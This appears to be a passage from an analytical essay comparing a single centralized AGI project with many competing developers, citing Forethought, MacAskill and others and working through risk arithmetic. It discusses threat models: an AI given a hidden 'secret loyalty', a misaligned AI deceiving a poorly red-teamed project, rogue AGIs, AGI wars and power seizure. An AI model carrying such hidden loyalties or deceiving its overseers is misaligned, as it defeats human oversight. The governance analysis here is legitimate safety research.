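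The games also fix the conditions that matter most in Fearon's theory, such as what each side knows and whether anyone can enforce a deal, so a high rate of conflict in a game does not show how often real principals would face those conditions. Running the same crisis several times with more capable models, changing one condition at a time, would be more informative. In one version the agents could keep secrets, in another they could verify each other's strength, and in a third they could sign agreements that the simulation enforced. If conflict remained common even with good information and enforceable agreements, bargaining theory would be missing something important about how these systems behave.

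## Whether fewer developers would be safer

If competition between many developers makes a catastrophe more likely, having fewer developers should reduce the risk. At the extreme, one project would build AGI and everyone else would stop trying, which would end the race but also remove the rivals who could expose the project's mistakes or resist its leaders.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) says that until recently, most discussion of AGI assumed that one system would end up controlling everything. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a Foresight Institute post, argues that as a result, the dangers of a single project have had too little attention.

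### The case for one project

Bostrom argues that a good singleton, a world with one supreme decision-maker, would solve some basic coordination problems that may have no solution in a world with many independent powers. The AI race could be such a problem, since a developer with no rivals would not need to trust anyone else to slow down. But Bostrom adds that singletons can also be bad or neutral.

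A singleton does not require a single developer. A set of global norms with effective enforcement would count as one, and ten companies could keep working under it. But a country with only one AGI project would still be in a race if another country had its own.

Most practical proposals concern a single country or a group of allies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that in 2024 a US commission on relations with China advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it control the supply of materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. In practice, this might amount to a ban on training frontier models outside the centralized project.

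A merged project could apply one set of safety standards and pool its members' chips. It might then pull far enough ahead of foreign rivals to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work may be most valuable. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers these advantages but tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good.

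#### An international project

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a more detailed plan in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He bases it on Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. MacAskill thinks even a short monopoly would help, because being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during very rapid progress.

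The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block anything, but it could not deploy a model without the consent of at least five of the other eight founders. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights.

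Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes another version of the plan and compares it with a project led by the United Nations. MacAskill expects his coalition to be more feasible and less prone to deadlock, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China.

He has since become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have a fairly small effect, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both would make the breathing space less valuable, while the danger of concentrating so much power would remain.

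### One careful project against ten developers

Suppose a single careful project has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Nobody else has an AGI that could contain the damage, so a failure means catastrophe. Suppose the alternative is ten developers who each have an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, perhaps because they check one another's work. The table shows the risk of catastrophe if one failure is enough to cause it and if it takes three.

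| Developers and their chance of failing | One failure is enough | It takes three failures |
|---|---|---|
| One project, 10% | 10% | 10% (nobody else can contain it) |
| Ten developers, 2% each | 18% | 0.09% |
| Ten developers, 10% each | 65% | 7.0% |
| Ten developers, 20% each | 89% | 32% |
| Ten developers, 2% each, half of it from a shared flaw | 11% | 1.0% |

If one failure is enough, ten developers with a 2 per cent failure rate each are nearly twice as dangerous as a single project with a 10 per cent rate. Each would need a rate of about 1 per cent for the ten to match the single project. If it takes three failures, the ten are more than 100 times as safe as the single project, and they would remain safer until their failure rates reached about 11.6 per cent each.

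Nobody knows how many failures it would take to cause a catastrophe. If the number is either one or three, a single project is safer if the chance that one is enough is above 54 per cent. But if racing raises each developer's failure rate from 2 to 10 per cent, that cutoff falls to 5 per cent, so even a small doubt about whether the other AGIs could contain a rogue one is a reason to prefer a single project.

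Shared flaws reduce the difference between one developer and many. In the last row of the table, half of each developer's 2 per cent risk comes from a flaw that makes all ten fail together. The overall risk falls to 11 per cent if one failure is enough, but rises about twelvefold if three failures are needed.

#### Would a monopoly be more careful?

Ending competition might improve safety less than it seems. Forethought points out that teams inside a single project could still race each other, and that regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Competition also rewards the kinds of safety that customers notice, and it gives rivals a motive to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to appear responsible.

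*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* objects to comparing a well-aligned single system with a poorly understood crowd of systems. A single system would also have to deal with a world that reacts to it. The paper is right that a fair comparison should include the faults of both arrangements. It also cites the internet, immune systems and ecological networks as evidence that systems with many parts can be resilient. But immune systems and ecosystems became resilient over a long history of failures, which the first AGIs will not have.

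Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AGIs, but they accept that a single AGI could be safer if the many fought frequent wars. People might die as bystanders in these wars even if many of the AGIs were on their side. Building a single AGI would mean risking misalignment once, while wars could bring a new risk every year.

The harder alignment is, the longer it takes for the cumulative risk of war among many AGIs to exceed the risk of relying on a single AGI. In their thought experiment, alignment has a 10 per cent chance of success, so relying on a single AGI carries a 90 per cent risk. If wars among many AGIs had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, the cumulative risk would take about 229 years to reach 90 per cent. If a single AGI instead had a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, the wars would become the greater danger within 11 years.

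### Concentration of power

A single project could also cause an existential catastrophe without any accident, if its leaders used the AGI to take permanent control. This is the main reason Forethought opposes merging the Western projects.

If the West had only one AGI project, outsiders would find it harder to detect a plot within it, because fewer people would have the skills and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Someone inside the project might give the AI a "secret loyalty", so that it appeared to serve the public but would obey one person when it mattered. The project could also keep its best systems for itself, while a company with competitors has to sell good products to keep up.

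The project would probably also be closer to the government. The US president has limited time and can supervise one project more closely than five. That might improve oversight, but it would also make the government and the project less independent of each other. A president who wanted to stay in power illegally would have fewer organisations to win over.

A well-designed project could limit some of these dangers. For example, many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project was immensely powerful.

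The prospect of so much power could also attract people willing to be ruthless, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that competition for the top positions would favour them. It adds that one organisation usually spends less than a whole industry on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). A misaligned AI might therefore find it easier to deceive a single project. These dangers could combine, because a leader who used AI to seize power would first have to trust the AI with that power.

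According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project might become a world government without anyone having planned it if AI improves itself fast enough. The project's rules would then have to be in place before it succeeded, since there might be no outside authority able to impose them later.

Suppose the single project's leaders in the earlier example also have an independent 5 per cent chance of seizing permanent control. The project's total risk rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent. Ten developers with a 2 per cent risk each are now the better choice for anyone less than 79 per cent sure that one failure is enough. However, ten developers would have ten sets of leaders, so each developer's 2 per cent would have to include the risk of its own leaders seizing power.

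Forethought is more confident that the effect of merging is unclear than that it is bad. Its verdict also reflects its fairly low estimate of the danger from misalignment, below 10 per cent. People who think misalignment is much more likely than a coup have more reason to want a single project, provided it would use its monopoly to go slower.

### Competition with China

A single Western project would still have a rival in China. A larger American lead would leave more time for safety, so merging the Western projects could reduce the pressure to race even if it sped up American research. But China might respond by merging its own projects.

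Suppose American developers would complete a takeoff in 24 months and Chinese developers in 31, giving the Americans a seven-month lead. If merging makes American research 1.5 times as fast, the merged project finishes in 16 months and its lead grows to 15 months. But if China speeds up by the same factor, it finishes in just under 21 months and the American lead shrinks to less than five months, which leaves less time for safety than the original seven.

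Merging might also slow American research, because of bureaucracy or because fewer teams would try different ideas. Forethought adds that China might try to slow American research too, for instance by blockading Taiwan. If the American government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically harder, even with a larger lead.

The effect on security is uncertain too. Suppose three companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of losing their best model to thieves. The chance that at least one of them loses its model is 49 per cent, so merging improves security if the combined project's risk is lower than that. The combined project would have fewer security systems to protect and better access to government help. But it would also be a more valuable target, and spies might attack it earlier and with more resources.

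Forethought thinks merging is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing AGI than to stop China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal it. The government could also provide strong security for several companies, or require them to have it.

### A few developers under common rules

The risk with three or five developers does not always fall between the risk with one and the risk with ten. When there are fewer developers, each has a larger share of the world's AI, so one failure does more damage. The table assumes that developers are equally powerful, that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, and that a catastrophe happens if failed systems hold at least 30 per cent of all AI resources.

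| Developers | Failures it takes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.38% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.09% |

Three is the most dangerous number of developers here, because any one of them can cause a catastrophe alone. If a catastrophe instead required the failure of developers holding more than half of all resources, two of the three would have to fail, and the risk would be only 0.12 per cent. Reducing the number of developers could therefore increase the danger if nothing else changed.

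Common rules could lower each developer's failure rate, and they are easier to agree on and enforce when there are only a few developers. Forethought suggests one option, a central body that must approve the training of any significantly more capable AI. Interest groups might capture that body, but its officials would not control an AGI of their own.

Another option is a central project that only pre-trains models and tests their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would keep the most dangerous stage within one project but give more of the resulting power to the companies.

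A third suggestion is to limit how far ahead the leader can get. The leader would have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power also counts improvements in algorithms. Competitors would get models about a year behind the leader's best if its effective computing power grew tenfold each year, but only a month behind if it grew tenfold in a month. The rule would make a decisive strategic advantage less likely, but thieves would have more places to steal powerful models from.

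Even if costs rise, more than one developer could remain. Suppose building AGI costs each developer $100 billion and the whole market is worth $250 billion. Two developers could split the market and cover their costs, but three could not. Forethought thinks the choice between one project and several matters less than the difference between good and bad versions of each.

A single project could also have some of the advantages of several if it divided authority internally. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, an operating system core that allows each component only the access it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one component cannot easily reach the rest. An AGI project could similarly ensure that no single person could train a model, change its instructions and also deploy it.

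### Getting from many to one

Even if a single project would be safer once it existed, trying to create one could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between developers or countries to get ahead of everyone else could end with a rival overtaking the leader, with a war, or with people losing control of the AI. They also argue that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, so an American bid for dominance could prompt it to start.

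The attempt could also provoke a preventive attack. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, rival powers might strike first if a takeover merely seemed credible. MacAskill writes that some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war if the United States built AGI alone. He counts these threats among the reasons for the United States to share the project.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent with many developers and would be 5 per cent with an established single project. Moving to a single project would then be worthwhile only if the move itself had less than about a 10.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the attempt had an even chance of success, and failure left many developers as before, the limit would be about 5.6 per cent.

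A merger by agreement should be less dangerous than a race for dominance. MacAskill's plan would let China join as a non-founding member. Countries that stayed outside would get a share of the profits and access to some models, provided they did not attack members or train frontier models without permission. Those that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. Outsiders would therefore have something to lose by sabotaging the project, but China would still have to accept the United States having a majority of the votes.

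The plan makes these terms temporary. Members would have to agree on a lasting arrangement within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then, however, whoever controlled the project might be powerful enough to ignore the other members.
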